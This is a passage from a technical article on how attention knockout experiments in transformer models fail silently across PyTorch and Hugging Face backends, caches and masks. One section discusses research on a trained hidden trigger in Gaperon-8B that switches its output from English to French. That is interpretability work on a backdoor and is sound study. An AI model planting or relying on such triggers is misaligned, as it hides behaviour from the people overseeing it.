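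Indexing head 5 in a mask of this kind raises an error. A programmer might fix the error by calling PyTorch's `expand` to give the mask eight heads, but those heads all share the same memory, so writing to head 5 changes all eight without a warning. Calling `clone` after `expand` gives each head its own copy.

Hugging Face's library also accepts functions that decide whether an edge stays open, given the batch, head, query and key indices. With eager attention and SDPA, these functions can't treat heads differently, because the code in *masking utils* builds one mask for all heads and passes only head index 0. A function meant to block an edge only in head 0 therefore blocks it in every head, while one meant for head 5 has no effect.

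### Edges that a sliding window has already closed

In a sliding-window layer, also called a local layer, each position can read only a fixed number of recent positions. *masking utils* and TransformerLens use the same rule. With a window of $W$, query position $r$ can read key position $c$ if

$$r - W < c \le r.$$

The window includes the query position, so a query can read at most $W-1$ positions back. For models without a causal mask, *masking utils* lets a position read up to $W$ positions away in either direction.

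Cutting an edge outside the sliding window changes the output by exactly zero, because the edge's score is already minus infinity. This result does not show whether the model uses the token in its full-attention layers.

This matters for knockouts that cover a band of layers. Suppose a prompt's last token comes 600 positions after the subject and local layers have a window of 512. A five-layer band then cuts the edge in very different numbers of layers, depending on the model:

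| Arrangement of layers | Layers in the band where the edge exists |
|---|---|
| All full attention | 5 |
| Local and full attention alternate | 2 or 3 |
| Five local layers, then one with full attention | 0 or 1 |

With the last arrangement, one band in six contains only local layers. As the experimenter moves the band through the model, the effect drops to zero at regular intervals, which a reader of the graph could mistake for a finding about what those layers do. The other bands each contain one full-attention layer, so they amount to single-layer cuts, which failed to reveal a real effect in Geva and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment.

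If knockout has a smaller effect in a model with local layers than in one with full attention throughout, this is therefore weak evidence that the first model relies less on the subject. The experimenter may have cut fewer edges, and local layers can still pass the information through the tokens in between. A fairer comparison would choose bands with the same number of full-attention layers and report how many open edges the code cut in each layer.

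The prompt "Beats Music is owned by" fits inside any ordinary sliding window, so the problem doesn't arise. It is more likely with long documents, conversations and images. In a dataset of mixed lengths, the edge may also exist in local layers for some prompts but not others, and the average effect then depends on prompt length.

Sliding windows also affect cuts that rely on an attention sink. Zhou and colleagues' ablation lets the current token read only itself and the first token. In a local layer of a long text, the first token falls outside the window, so the current token gets all the weight and the method loses the protection the sink was meant to provide.

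### Replacing the mask reopens the window

A model that mixes local and full-attention layers normally builds a separate mask for each kind. But if the user supplies a four-dimensional mask, Hugging Face's library uses it instead of the model's own masks. The function for local layers in *masking utils* returns the supplied mask unchanged, so the sliding window is not applied. An ordinary causal mask with one edge blocked therefore turns every local layer into a full-attention layer with that edge missing.

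If six tokens have equal attention scores and values from 1 to 6, the sixth position in a layer with a window of 3 normally averages tokens 4, 5 and 6, which gives 5.0. Blocking token 4 within the existing window raises the output to 5.5. Replacing the window mask with a fresh causal mask that blocks only token 4 makes the position average tokens 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, which lowers the output to 3.4. The experimenter would then report a drop of 1.6, when the real effect is a rise of 0.5.

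In a 2,000-token text with a window of 512, using the fresh mask to cut one edge would also open 1,107,816 edges in every local head. Running the model with the fresh mask and no blocked edges exposes the mistake only if the text is longer than the window, because otherwise the fresh mask and the sliding-window mask are identical.

The knockout has to narrow the existing mask, so that an edge stays open only if both the mask and the knockout allow it. One way is to write minus infinity for the blocked edges into the mask that each layer already receives. In TransformerLens, the score hook runs after the sliding-window mask is applied, so blocking another score there doesn't reopen the edges outside the window.

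Hugging Face's mask-building functions accept an `and_mask_function`, which adds a restriction to the base mask, and an `or_mask_function`, which opens extra edges. A knockout function that returns False for the chosen edge and True for all others works as the `and_mask_function`. If it is passed as the `or_mask_function` instead, the chosen edge stays open because the base mask allows it, and every other edge opens too, including those to future tokens.

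### How the mask changes during generation

When a model generates text, it usually stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. It first processes the whole prompt in one pass, called prefill. Then it decodes, processing one new token at a time and reading the earlier keys and values from the cache.

The attention weights have one row per new token and one column per stored or new token, as Hugging Face explains. For a ten-token prompt, they form a 10 × 10 matrix during prefill, then 1 × 11 and 1 × 12 matrices in the next two steps. Token positions keep increasing even though each of these later matrices has only one row, as *How the KV Cache Works in HuggingFace Transformers* (jifengwu2k, 2026) traces in the Qwen3 model. In the ten-token example, the prompt would have positions 0 to 9 and the next tokens 10, 11 and so on.

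A hook that refers to rows by number can fail once decoding starts. If row 9 is the prompt's last token during prefill, then in the first decoding step index 9 raises an error, while the slice 9:10 is empty and cuts nothing.

Row −1 exists in every pass but refers to a different token each time. During prefill it is the last prompt token, and afterwards it is the token the model has just written. A cut meant for one position is therefore repeated throughout the answer. Some software splits long prompts into chunks, and Osaka and colleagues used chunks of 128 tokens in some runs. With chunking, row −1 is the last token of each chunk, so the hook would also cut edges at positions in the middle of the prompt.

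A cut that starts at the first decoding step can't affect the first answer token, because the model predicts that token from the last row of the prefill. If the answer is a single token, such as "Apple", the cut can't change it.

SDPA may have no mask to edit during decoding. With the default cache and no padding, *masking utils* returns `None` for a single new token in a full-attention layer, which lets SDPA use a faster kernel, but it still builds a mask in a local layer whose window is full. A hook that edits the mask only if one exists would skip the full-attention layers and act only in the local ones, where the window already masks the edge to a distant token. Eager attention, which Osaka and colleagues used, always builds the causal mask.

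TransformerLens raises an error if the numbers of stored and new tokens don't match the number of columns, which catches some of these mistakes. But a knockout written into its permanent mask can still go wrong, because the library keeps one large mask and takes the rows and columns it needs from the end. If the mask covers 1,024 positions, a ten-token prompt uses rows and columns 1,014 to 1,023. Blocking the cell at row 9, column 2 has no effect on that prompt. Blocking row 1,023, column 1,016 does stop the last token from reading position 2, but the cut moves one token to the right with each new token, so after the first one the same cell refers to position 3.

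### Column numbers in a windowed cache

In local layers, the cache stops growing at the window size, according to Hugging Face's *Cache strategies*, which names Mistral and Gemma 2 as examples. The cache then discards its oldest tokens, so column 0 no longer holds position 0. In Llama 4, the cache of some layers also stops growing at a fixed chunk size.

With a window of 4 and the same ten-token prompt, the new token in the first decoding step is at position 10. A full-attention layer has columns for positions 0 to 10, but a local layer has only four, for positions 7 to 10. If a hook blocks column 3 in every layer, it cuts the edge to position 3 in the full-attention layers, but in the local layers it stops the new token from attending to itself, at this step and every later one. The same hook works correctly in the local layers during prefill, because they still have a column for every prompt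 token.

The column to cut is the token's position minus the position of the oldest key in the layer, which is 7 in the first decoding step. For position 3, the subtraction gives −4. Python counts negative indices from the end, so in a four-column tensor this selects column 0 and cuts position 7 instead. The code must first check that the token is still in the window and cut nothing if it isn't.

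Library developers have made offset mistakes too. *Fix mask slicing for models with HybridCache* (Cyrilvallez, 2025) reported that Hugging Face's code had sliced the mask wrongly whenever the text was longer than the window, and that with padding, the models produced garbage. A knockout study run on an affected version would have had a faulty baseline.

### What the cache already holds when the cut begins

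A cut made during decoding blocks new attention but doesn't remove information that earlier tokens already hold. If the question's tokens attended to an image during prefill, their cached keys and values can carry information about it. The answer's tokens can still use that information after the experimenter cuts every edge from the answer to the image.

Osaka and colleagues therefore state for each cut which tokens lose access to the image, when the cut begins and what stays in the cache. In their follow-up tasks, the model first processed the image, an opening question or request, and a fixed reply, all with full access, and the cache kept the results. The researchers could then block access to the image for the next question, the answer, or both.

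For the answer, a cutoff of 0 tokens starts the cut at the marker tokens that open the assistant's turn, so the cut includes the row that predicts the first answer token. A cutoff of 64 starts it at the row that predicts answer token 65.

Osaka and colleagues could also restrict a cut to layers above a chosen one, but an edge was cut if either the layer condition or the token condition applied. Combining "upper layers" with "after 64 tokens" therefore cuts the upper layers from the start and all layers after token 64, rather than only the upper layers after token 64. For conclusions about late generation, they used the token condition alone.

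When Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered a counting question directly, stopping the answer tokens from attending to the image caused no observed loss of accuracy. Stopping the question tokens from attending to the image did reduce accuracy if the cut started below about layer 44 of 64. An experimenter who tested only the answer tokens might have concluded that the model didn't need the image.

When answers reasoned step by step, however, blocking attention from the answer to the image lowered accuracy, even though the question tokens could still attend to it. Starting the cut after 32 answer tokens still caused about two thirds of the loss caused by starting it after 1 token. Starting it after 64 caused only a small loss.

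Another experiment shows directly that the contents of the cache matter. Osaka and colleagues had the model reprocess the first 64 tokens of an answer, once with attention from the question to the image and once without it. The text was the same both times, but the cached keys and values differed. They then blocked attention to the image from token 65 on and compared accuracy with an otherwise identical run without that cut.

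| Where the 64 tokens came from | Could the question read the image in the replay? | Accuracy without and with the cut | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run with access | Yes | 87%, 81% | 6 |
| Run with access | No | 80%, 66% | 14 |
| Run without access | Yes | 83%, 67% | 16 |
| Run without access | No | 69%, 33% | 36 |

For both sets of tokens, the cut did more damage when the question tokens had been unable to attend to the image. This is good evidence that a later cut's effect depends on what the model stored earlier, but it doesn't identify which stored keys and values caused the difference. The model also generated the rest of each answer freely, so the runs could diverge after token 64.

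A cut made after a fixed number of tokens can also fall at different stages of different answers. In a follow-up task that depended on the colors of certain objects, Osaka and colleagues timed the cut by what the model had written. If the question had access to the image, cutting just before the first of these colors lowered the score by 16.7 percentage points. Cutting after the text contained enough information for the answer did not lower the score. By then, the model may have been using its own text, or it may already have computed the answer.

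The normal run has to use the same generation settings as the knockout run. Osaka and colleagues ran the model either on one example at a time in 128-token chunks or on four at a time without chunks. On one set of 50 images, the measured loss was 24 points in one setting and 28 in the other, so they never compared runs across the two. They also checked the cache by generating answers with and without it, and all 211 pairs matched token for token.

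### Zeroing entries in the cache

Some experiments overwrite a position's cached keys and values with zeros. The position then adds nothing to the attention output, but it still takes some softmax weight because a zero key gives a score of 0. Rotary position encoding does not change this, because a rotated zero vector is still zero.

Let $S$ be the sum of the exponentials of the scores at the positions left alone. If the code zeroes $n$ positions, the head's output is

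$$\frac{S}{S+n} \times \text{(output with those positions masked)}.$$

The $n$ zeroed positions act like the learned sink in gpt-oss with $b = \log n$, reducing the attention weight on every other position the head reads.

In the four-key example, $S$ is 10.36 when key 2 is removed. The output is 1.75 without a cut, 1.64 when key 2's score is masked, and 1.50 when its key and value are zeroed, so zeroing lowers the output more than twice as much as masking does. With nine zeroed positions beside the same three remaining keys, the output would be 0.88, while masking all nine would still give 1.64. Zeroing and masking give similar outputs in a head where a strong sink dominates $S$.

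The same arithmetic applies to caches that reserve a fixed number of columns. The unused columns contain zeros, and the model's mask normally blocks them. If an experimenter's replacement mask doesn't block them, they also receive attention. With 1,024 columns and only the four keys from the example stored, the 1,020 empty columns would receive 98.6% of the attention.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies a hidden trigger in the language model Gaperon-8B. The model's developers had trained it to switch from English to French after three particular Latin words, which make up nine tokens. Kulumba and colleagues measured how much the model's logits at the last position favored French words over English ones, then zeroed the cached keys and values at the trigger positions in different sets of the model's 32 layers,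 numbered from 0.

- Zeroing one layer at a time pointed to layers 0 and 17 as the critical ones.
- Zeroing from layer 0 upward kept the model strongly in favor of English, however many further layers they included.
- Zeroing only late layers had no effect. When they extended the range backward, the preference for French weakened gradually until they reached layer 17.

The last result supports their conclusion that the trigger information has already reached the last position by the late layers, so the trigger's own keys and values no longer matter in those layers. The upward series is less informative, because zeroing layer 0 was already enough to stop the switch.

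Layer 17's role is less certain. When Kulumba and colleagues ran the model with a corrupted trigger, restoring that layer's normal attention output recovered 22% of the effect on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts. But neither removing the layer's whole attention output nor knocking out individual heads suppressed the trigger enough to confirm the layer's importance. They describe its contribution as unstable across prompts.

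Kulumba and colleagues interpret the operation, which they call masking, as blocking attention to the trigger. But the nine zeroed positions would still receive attention weight, leaving less for the other positions. Zeroing nine unrelated positions would show how much of the effect comes from this lost weight. Zeroing also affects every query position that can attend to the trigger, including the trigger tokens themselves. The effect at layer 0 could therefore arise because the trigger tokens can no longer attend to each other, rather than because the last position can no longer attend to them. Masking only the edges from the last position to the earlier trigger tokens would distinguish between these explanations.

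Deleting entries from the cache removes them from the softmax, but it can also shift the positions of later tokens. In the Qwen3 code that jifengwu2k describes, a new token's default position is the number of tokens in the cache. Deleting nine of them therefore makes the next token's position nine too low, which changes its encoded distance from every earlier token. To avoid this, the experimenter has to supply the position the token would have had without the deletion, or leave the cache intact and mask the scores.

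Replacing cached entries with those from another input avoids both zero keys and shifted positions. Osaka and colleagues replaced an image's stored keys and values with those of an image with a different correct count. When they did this before the model had written the relevant colors, its answers moved toward the other image's count. As a check, they replaced the entries with ones recomputed from the same image, and the generated text was identical in all 59 cases. Replacement tests whether the answer depends on what the image shows, rather than whether the model needs to read the image at all, which is what a knockout tests.

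## How can a fused kernel ignore the intervention without an error?

A fused kernel computes attention in one operation, using only the arguments that the program passes to it. If a knockout edits some other tensor, or if the surrounding code drops the edited mask before calling the kernel, attention runs as usual. The surrounding code can also lose the causal mask, which unintentionally lets tokens attend to later tokens. Some of these failures also happen in eager attention.

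### How FlashAttention avoids storing the weights

Eager attention writes the full matrix of scores to the GPU's main memory, reads it back to compute the softmax, then writes the weights and reads them back to multiply them by the values. For a text of 10,000 tokens, each matrix has 100 million entries per head, and moving them takes longer than the arithmetic. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoids most of these reads and writes by processing the keys in blocks that fit into the GPU's small, fast on-chip memory.

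The difficulty is that softmax divides by a sum over the whole row, which the kernel doesn't know until it has processed every block. FlashAttention therefore keeps three running quantities for each query: the largest score so far ($m$), the sum of the exponentials so far ($\ell$) and the output so far ($o$). For each new block of keys, the kernel

1. loads the block's keys and values into on-chip memory;
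2. computes the query's scores for these keys only;
3. updates the maximum to $m'$, the larger of $m$ and the highest score in the block;
4. updates the sum and the output, then reuses the memory that held the block's scores.

The updates in the last step are

$$\ell' = e^{m-m'}\,\ell + \sum_{k \in \text{block}} e^{s_k-m'}, \qquad o' = \frac{1}{\ell'}\left(e^{m-m'}\,\ell\, o + \sum_{k \in \text{block}} e^{s_k-m'}\,v_k\right),$$

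where $s_k$ and $v_k$ are the score and value of key $k$. If the block contains a new highest score, the factor $e^{m-m'}$ scales down everything accumulated before it. The final output equals that of ordinary softmax attention, apart from rounding.

The four-key example, with scores of 2.0, 1.5, 0.8 and −0.3 and values from 1 to 4, fits into two blocks of two keys. The order of the blocks doesn't affect the result, and starting with keys 3 and 4 makes the maximum change partway through:

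| After processing | Maximum | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys 3 and 4 | 0.8 | 1.33 | 3.25 |
| Keys 1 and 2 | 2.0 | 2.01 | 1.75 |

In the second block, the kernel multiplies the earlier contributions by $e^{0.8-2.0}$, or 0.30, and arrives at the usual output of 1.75. It multiplies key 2's value by $e^{1.5-2.0}$, or 0.61, and divides by 2.01 only after summing all the contributions, so it never computes key 2's attention weight of 0.30.

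A PyTorch hook can act only between operations, and the whole calculation above is a single operation. The hook can change the queries, keys and values that go in or the output that comes out, but it has no matrix of weights to edit. The kernel saves $m$ and $\ell$ for computing gradients, so a program can calculate any weight afterwards as $e^{s_k-m}/\ell$, but editing that calculated weight has no effect on the output.

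In a test with GPT-2 medium and 1,024 tokens, FlashAttention cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the time for a forward and backward pass from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, even though it did more arithmetic. Because the savings are this large, experimenters often run a fused kernel without having chosen one.

Fused kernels can still block edges if they support the kind of mask the experimenter needs. Dao and colleagues include masking as an optional step inside the kernel. *FlashMask-3* (2026) describes FlashAttention as handling only some masks natively, whereas FlexAttention compiles a kernel for any masking rule the user writes as a function.

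### SDPA may or may not run FlashAttention

SDPA is a PyTorch function, and FlashAttention is one of several kernels it can call. The others include a memory-efficient kernel and a "math" version built from ordinary operations. NVIDIA's cuDNN library also has an operation called SDPA, which uses the FlashAttention-2 algorithm according to NVIDIA's *Attention*.

Code outside SDPA cannot access the attention weights, whichever kernel runs. Even in PyTorch's published reference code for SDPA, the weights exist only inside the function, which returns just the output.

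A mask does reach the computation. If the FlashAttention kernel can't handle the mask, SDPA normally switches to another kernel that can. *SAFE-DiT* (Yin, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured how this switch affects speed and memory in image generators running on PyTorch 2.8. On long sequences, attention was 4.1 to 5.8 times slower with a mask than without one, even though the mask blocked nothing. Removing the mask from the model Lumina-Next reduced peak memory from 94.1 to 24.7 gigabytes for images of 2,560 by 2,560 pixels.

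Speed and memory use can therefore give a first hint that a knockout has failed. If a knockout on a very long input runs as fast as the normal run and uses no more memory, the mask may never have reached the kernel. On a prompt of ten tokens, the difference in speed and memory would be too small to notice.

A program can also restrict SDPA to the FlashAttention kernel. In the forum post *Scaled_dot_product_attention, bf16, with my attn_mask*, a user did this with a float mask and got an error, which is much better than a knockout that does nothing.

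### What does the SDPA function in Transformers do?

Models in the Transformers library don't call PyTorch's SDPA directly. They call a function named `sdpa_attention_forward`, which prepares the arguments in this order:

1. If the user has requested attention weights, it logs a warning that SDPA can't return them and recommends eager attention. It logs this only once per program, so the message is easy to miss.
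2. For grouped-query attention, it decides whether PyTorch can share the keys and values between heads. If there is a mask, it makes a copy for every query head instead, which uses more memory but gives the same result.
3. It finds out whether the layer is causal. The default is yes.
4. It turns the causal setting off if there is a mask or only one query.
5. If the causal setting is still on and there are more keys than queries, it keeps only the first keys, as many as there are queries. This removes empty slots from a cache of fixed size.
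6. If the model adds a learned bias for relative position, it merges the bias with the mask.
7. It calls PyTorch's SDPA, which runs one of the kernels.
8. It returns the attention output, and `None` in place of the weights.

The function also has no parameter for Gemma 2's score cap, as described earlier.

Step 4 is the most dangerous for a knockout. It exists because SDPA, according to PyTorch's documentation, raises an error when given both a mask and `is_causal=True`. Transformers avoids the error by treating any mask as if it already contains the causal pattern. If the mask blocks only the edges to cut, every position can also attend to all later tokens.

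An experimenter can easily remove causal masking by accident. For a prompt without padding, *masking utils* passes `None` to the full-attention layers under SDPA, as it does during decoding, so a pre-hook has no mask to edit. If the hook creates a mask of zeros and writes minus infinity into the chosen cells, it blocks the intended edges, but the remaining zeros let tokens attend to later positions.

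Suppose the query in the four-key example is the fourth of six tokens, and the two later tokens have scores of 1.0 and 0.5 and values of 5 and 6. The experimenter wants to cut the edge to key 2:

| Mask | Weight on later tokens | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, no cut | 0 | 1.75 |
| Causal, key 2 blocked | 0 | 1.64 |
| Only key 2 blocked | 0.30 | 2.75 |

The correct cut lowers the output by 0.11, but the incomplete mask raises it by 1.00. Both set the weight on key 2 to exactly zero, so checking only that weight would not reveal the problem.

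Measuring only the last position doesn't avoid the error. That position has no later tokens to attend to, so its attention is correct in the first layer that uses the incomplete mask. But earlier positions do attend to later tokens in that layer, which changes their keys and values in the following layers, and the last position attends to those.

The error can also make the model look better than it is. Experimenters often measure the probability of a known answer by running the prompt and the answer through the model together. If positions can attend to later tokens, the position that should predict an answer token has direct access to that token.

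Running the same code with an empty list of edges exposes the mistake, because an all-zero mask still turns off the causal setting.

Eager attention has no causal setting, so only the mask stops tokens from attending to later ones. A hook that edits the existing mask keeps the causal pattern, but passing the model a four-dimensional mask that blocks only the knocked-out edges removes it in eager attention too.

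A program can lose the causal pattern even if it supplies no mask. The example attention module in a PyTorch tutorial on SDPA sets `is_causal` to false outside training mode. Knockout experiments run outside training mode, so if a model built from this module is given a whole prompt, its tokens can attend to later tokens.

### Editing weights that the model has already used

An attention module in Transformers returns the attention output and, in eager mode, the attention weights for inspection. By the time the module returns the weights, it has already multiplied them by the values and passed the result through $W_O$, and the rest of the layer uses only the output.

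A hook on the module's output can therefore set a weight to zero without changing the model's prediction. In the four-key example, the edited row would be 0.50, 0, 0.15 and 0.05, but the head's output would still be 1.75 instead of 1.15. If the program saves the edited tensor, the saved weight for that edge will be zero, and an experimenter who plots it would see what looks like a successful knockout with no effect.

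Here the fused backends can be safer because they return `None` for the weights, so any hook code that changes a cell raises a Python error. The failure becomes silent again if the programmer suppresses the error by making the hook skip missing weights.

Some older models in Transformers also accept a `head_mask`, which switches off whole heads. According to Hugging Face's documentation for several of these models, every attention implementation except eager ignores it. A researcher who used it under SDPA would see no change in the output and could wrongly conclude that the heads don't matter.

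PyTorch's `MultiheadAttention` module has a related trap, because requesting the attention weights can change which mask it applies. PyTorch's *make is_causal a hint and force attn_mask to be set* turned the module's `is_causal` argument into a hint about the user-supplied mask. The module discards that mask and applies an ordinary causal one if the hint is true, there is no padding mask, and the caller hasn't requested weights. The forum answer *Causal masking hint* explains that this lets PyTorch use a faster fused implementation.

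If the supplied mask is causal but also blocks a few extra edges, those edges open again. Setting `need_weights=True` to inspect the attention hides the problem, because it makes the module use the supplied mask. The weights on the blocked edges are then zero and the code seems correct, but the edges are still open in the main experiment, which doesn't request weights. Setting `is_causal` to false for any mask that is not purely causal avoids this.

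### Which masks does each backend accept?

Transformers builds a different kind of mask for each backend:

| Backend | Mask that the library builds | Can it block a single edge? |
|---|---|---|
| Eager | Four-dimensional float mask | Yes |
| SDPA | Four-dimensional boolean mask, or `None` | Yes |
| FlashAttention 2, 3 and 4 | Two-dimensional padding mask, or `None` | No |
| FlexAttention | `BlockMask`, built from a masking function | Yes |

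The padding mask for FlashAttention has one entry per token, not one per pair of tokens, so it can hide a token from every position but can't hide it from only some of them.

Passing the knockout to the mask builder as an `and_mask_function` works in eager attention and SDPA but fails silently in FlashAttention. The code in *masking utils* accepts the function, combines it with the causal rule and passes the result to the FlashAttention mask builder, which ignores it. That builder returns the padding mask or `None`, and FlashAttention applies its own causal setting. The model runs without an error, but the knockout removes no edges.

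Passing a complete four-dimensional mask usually causes a more visible failure. *masking utils* returns such a mask unchanged before it checks which backend is in use, so the mask reaches the FlashAttention code. Hugging Face documents that this backend doesn't accept four-dimensional masks, but the code doesn't check the number of dimensions.

The code from Hugging Face (2025) treats any mask it receives as a padding mask. It flattens the mask into a list and takes the positions of the nonzero entries as the positions of real tokens. For one ten-token prompt, a 10 × 10 mask becomes a list of 100 entries. In a boolean causal mask, the second row's nonzero entries are at positions 10 and 11 in this list, but the tokens are numbered only 0 to 9. PyTorch then raises an indexing error, which on a GPU may appear only at a later line of the program.

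A float mask has a second problem. The code selects the mask's nonzero entries, which are the blocked cells. With a causal mask, the code still runs past the end of a prompt of three or more tokens and fails.

An error is less certain during generation. With one new token and one text, the mask has a single row, so its flattened form has one entry per stored token and every index is valid. The code also passes the kernel a table of text lengths that has three dimensions instead of one. A kernel that checks the table's shape would raise an error, but one that doesn't could return a wrong result.

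### How a custom attention function can lose the causal mask

The Transformers library lets users register their own attention function under a new name, which is a natural way to add a knockout. But the library looks up the mask builder under the same name. If the user hasn't registered a mask builder there, *masking utils* returns `None`, and the layers receive no mask. A four-dimensional mask that the user passes to the model still reaches the layers, because the library checks for that first.

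The result depends on the code inside the custom function. If it is a copy of the eager code, it adds a mask only when it receives one, so without one every position can attend to later positions. The knockout may still be correct, but it is applied to a model without causal masking.

If the custom function calls `sdpa_attention_forward` without a mask, the causal setting stays on, so a single short prompt still gives the right output and hides the mistake. But without the mask, the model doesn't block padding or apply sliding windows, so errors appear only in padded batches or in texts longer than the window.

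A different failure occurs when the program processes a long prompt in chunks. Suppose each chunk has 128 tokens. At the second chunk, there are 128 queries and 256 keys. Without a mask, `sdpa_attention_forward` treats the last 128 keys as empty cache slots and removes them, so the new tokens can attend only to tokens in the first chunk, not to one another or themselves.

In May 2026, a contributor who had run into the missing causal mask added a warning to the documentation. According to Transformers' *Warn about forgetting attention mask functions*, someone who changes only a minor detail of a model's attention can silently discard causal masking, after which "the model starts to cheat". The contributor also added a line to the example code to register a mask builder. The library itself behaves as before, so a program that omits the builder still runs without an error.

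Copying the new example can also fail, because it registers `sdpa_mask`, which is meant for functions that call SDPA. A function based on the eager code needs `eager_mask` instead. For an unpadded prompt, `sdpa_mask` returns `None` and leaves causal masking to SDPA, so a function copied from the eager code would again let tokens attend to later ones. For a padded prompt, it returns a boolean mask, which blocks nothing in eager code.

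### The 2024 Llama bug

A similar mismatch once affected the Transformers library's own models. In 2024, Llama used SDPA by default, but its attention layer fell back to the eager code if a user requested attention weights. For texts of equal length, the model had already skipped building a causal mask because SDPA would apply its own. The eager code therefore received no mask, and every token could attend to later ones.

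The forum post *Why are Llama2 attention weights not lower triangular?* shows the symptom in the printed attention weights of one Llama 2 head, for the six tokens of "Cats chase dogs". The first token should have attended only to itself, but it gave itself a weight of 0.35 and the five later tokens a total of 0.65.

According to a reply, the library used SDPA by default and did not return the causal mask. The problem also affected the layer's output, although this explanation implies that only the printed matrix was wrong. Each row summed to one across all six tokens, so the softmax had included future tokens, and the fallback code computed the layer's output from those same weights.

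Transformers' *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True* corrected this by making Llama build a mask whenever the user requested attention weights. It made the same correction for Cohere, Gemma, DBRX, OLMo and JetMoE, most of which had copied Llama's masking code, and added tests that compare the outputs of SDPA and eager attention in that case.

The bug was a particular problem for knockout experiments because requesting the weights is an obvious way to check a cut. If an experimenter requested them only in the knockout run, the measured effect would have included the loss of the causal mask. If both runs requested them, the comparison would have been consistent, but the model could have attended to later tokens in both. The SDPA function no longer falls back to the eager code, and instead returns `None` with a warning.

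### How can each failure be recognized?

If a kernel ignores the knockout, runs with and without it should give identical outputs, or outputs that differ only by rounding, as long as both use the same backend. Using different backends makes the failure harder to detect because their outputs can differ even without a knockout. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) replaced a model's attention function with an eager version that has hooks, and in float32 the modified model's logits differed from the original's by up to 0.00006 on 48 test items. In bfloat16, Yin and colleagues found that removing a mask that blocked nothing changed the attention output by 0.22%, because the kernels add numbers in a different order.

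Differences this small can still change a yes-or-no result. *Mind the Spike* (2026) studied whether image tokens in vision-language models develop extremely large internal values. In eight models, switching between SDPA and eager attention changed the answer in 2 to 35 of 200 runs. An experimenter who compares a normal SDPA run with an eager run whose hook does nothing could therefore find a few changed results and attribute them to the knockout.

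| Backend or module | Where the knockout is | What happens | Visible symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | Returned weights | The model has already used them | Normal output, although the saved weights look cut |
| SDPA or FlashAttention | Returned weights | There are no weights to edit | Python error, or normal output if the hook skips `None` |
| SDPA | New mask with only the blocked edges | Cuts the edges but opens the future | Output changes even with no edges listed |
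| FlashAttention | `and_mask_function` | The mask builder never uses it | Normal output |
| FlashAttention | Four-dimensional mask | The code treats it as padding | Usually an indexing error |
| Custom copy of eager code | Inside the function, with no mask builder | Opens the future | Weight on later tokens, suspiciously good predictions |
| Custom function that calls SDPA | Inside the function, with no mask builder | Drops padding masks and sliding windows | Correct on a short prompt, wrong in padded batches or long texts |
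| `MultiheadAttention` with `is_causal=True` and `need_weights=False` | Supplied mask, with no padding mask | An ordinary causal mask replaces it | Normal output, but the cut works when weights are requested |
| Llama with SDPA before the 2024 fix | Any, with weights requested | Opens the future for texts of equal length | Output changes when weights are requested |

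## Where can the cut be placed so that the model uses it?

A cut works only if it changes a tensor that the model hasn't used yet. That can be the mask on its way into a layer, the scores before the softmax, or the weights before the model multiplies them by the values. Four routes reach at least one of these tensors:

| Route | Cuts before or after the softmax | Can it cut single heads? | Main cost | Main limit |
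|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the mask entering a layer | Before | Yes, with a mask for each head | Memory for the masks | Needs eager attention or SDPA |
| Hook scores or weights | Either | Yes | Full score and weight matrices | Depends on the library's attention code |
| Register a custom attention function | Either | Yes | The same as eager attention | Works only if the model calls the function |
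| Write a FlexAttention rule | Before | Yes | Compiling the kernel | The weights stay out of reach |

### Editing the mask that enters a layer

A pre-hook on the attention module can replace the mask just before the module runs:

```python
def cut(module, args, kwargs):
    mask = kwargs["attention_mask"]
    if mask is None:
        raise RuntimeError("There is no mask to edit")
    mask = mask.expand(-1, n_heads, -1, -1).clone()
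    blocked = False if mask.dtype == torch.bool else float("-inf")
    mask[:, head, query, key] = blocked
    kwargs["attention_mask"] = mask
    return args, kwargs

layer.self_attn.register_forward_pre_hook(cut, with_kwargs=True)
```

The hook edits a copy of the existing mask, made with `clone`, so the causal pattern and any sliding window stay in place. The copy is needed because the Transformers library passes the same mask tensor to every layer of the same type. If a hook at layer 9 wrote into the original, it would also cut the edge in all later layers of that type. A knockout meant for layers 9 to 13 would then continue past layer 13, and its effect would probably look too large.

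For 2,000 tokens and 32 heads, a separate mask for each head takes 256 megabytes in a 16-bit format. If the cut applies to all heads, the code can leave out `expand`, and the copied mask takes 8 megabytes.

The error for a missing mask matters under SDPA, which often receives `None`. Loading the model with eager attention is the simplest remedy.

### What must change in the 2023 knockout code?

The notebook that Geva and colleagues released also makes the cut through the attention mask. It is for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, and they note that it runs unchanged on other sizes of GPT-2.

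The notebook wraps the attention module of each chosen layer. The wrapper builds a lower-triangular matrix of ones, writes 0 into the cells to cut and copies the matrix for every head. It then subtracts the matrix from 1 and multiplies the result by the data type's minimum value, which gives an additive mask. The wrapper passes this mask to the attention module in place of the model's own.

Moving the code from GPT-2 to a Llama-style model requires changing `transformer.h` to `model.layers` and `attn` to `self_attn`, as the mappings in TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* show. The larger change is to edit the model's own mask instead of building a new causal mask, which would omit the model's padding mask and any sliding-window limits.

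The wrapper also sizes its matrix by the number of tokens in the current pass. This works for the original experiment, which needed only one pass to predict the next token, but with a KV cache the code must also count the stored keys.

### Hooks in HookedTransformer

TransformerLens offers named hook points inside attention. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, each point is a small module that returns its input unchanged unless the user attaches a function. A cut before the softmax needs only a few lines:

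```python
def cut(scores, hook):
    scores[:, head, query, key] = float("-inf")
    return scores

model.run_with_hooks(
    tokens,
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.9.attn.hook_attn_scores", cut)],
)
```

HookedTransformer, the library's older system, has its own attention code. The source of TransformerLens gives this order:

1. Compute the queries, keys and values, and run a hook on each.
2. Compute the scores and apply the score cap, if the model has one.
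3. Replace the scores of future and padding tokens with minus infinity.
4. Run the score hook, `hook_attn_scores`.
5. Apply the softmax.
6. Replace any NaN weight with zero.
7. Run the weight hook, `hook_pattern`.
8. Multiply the weights by the values, run `hook_z` on the result and apply $W_O$.

In the four-key example, where the normal output is 1.75, edits aimed at key 2 have these effects:

| Hook | Edit | Output | What else the edit reaches |
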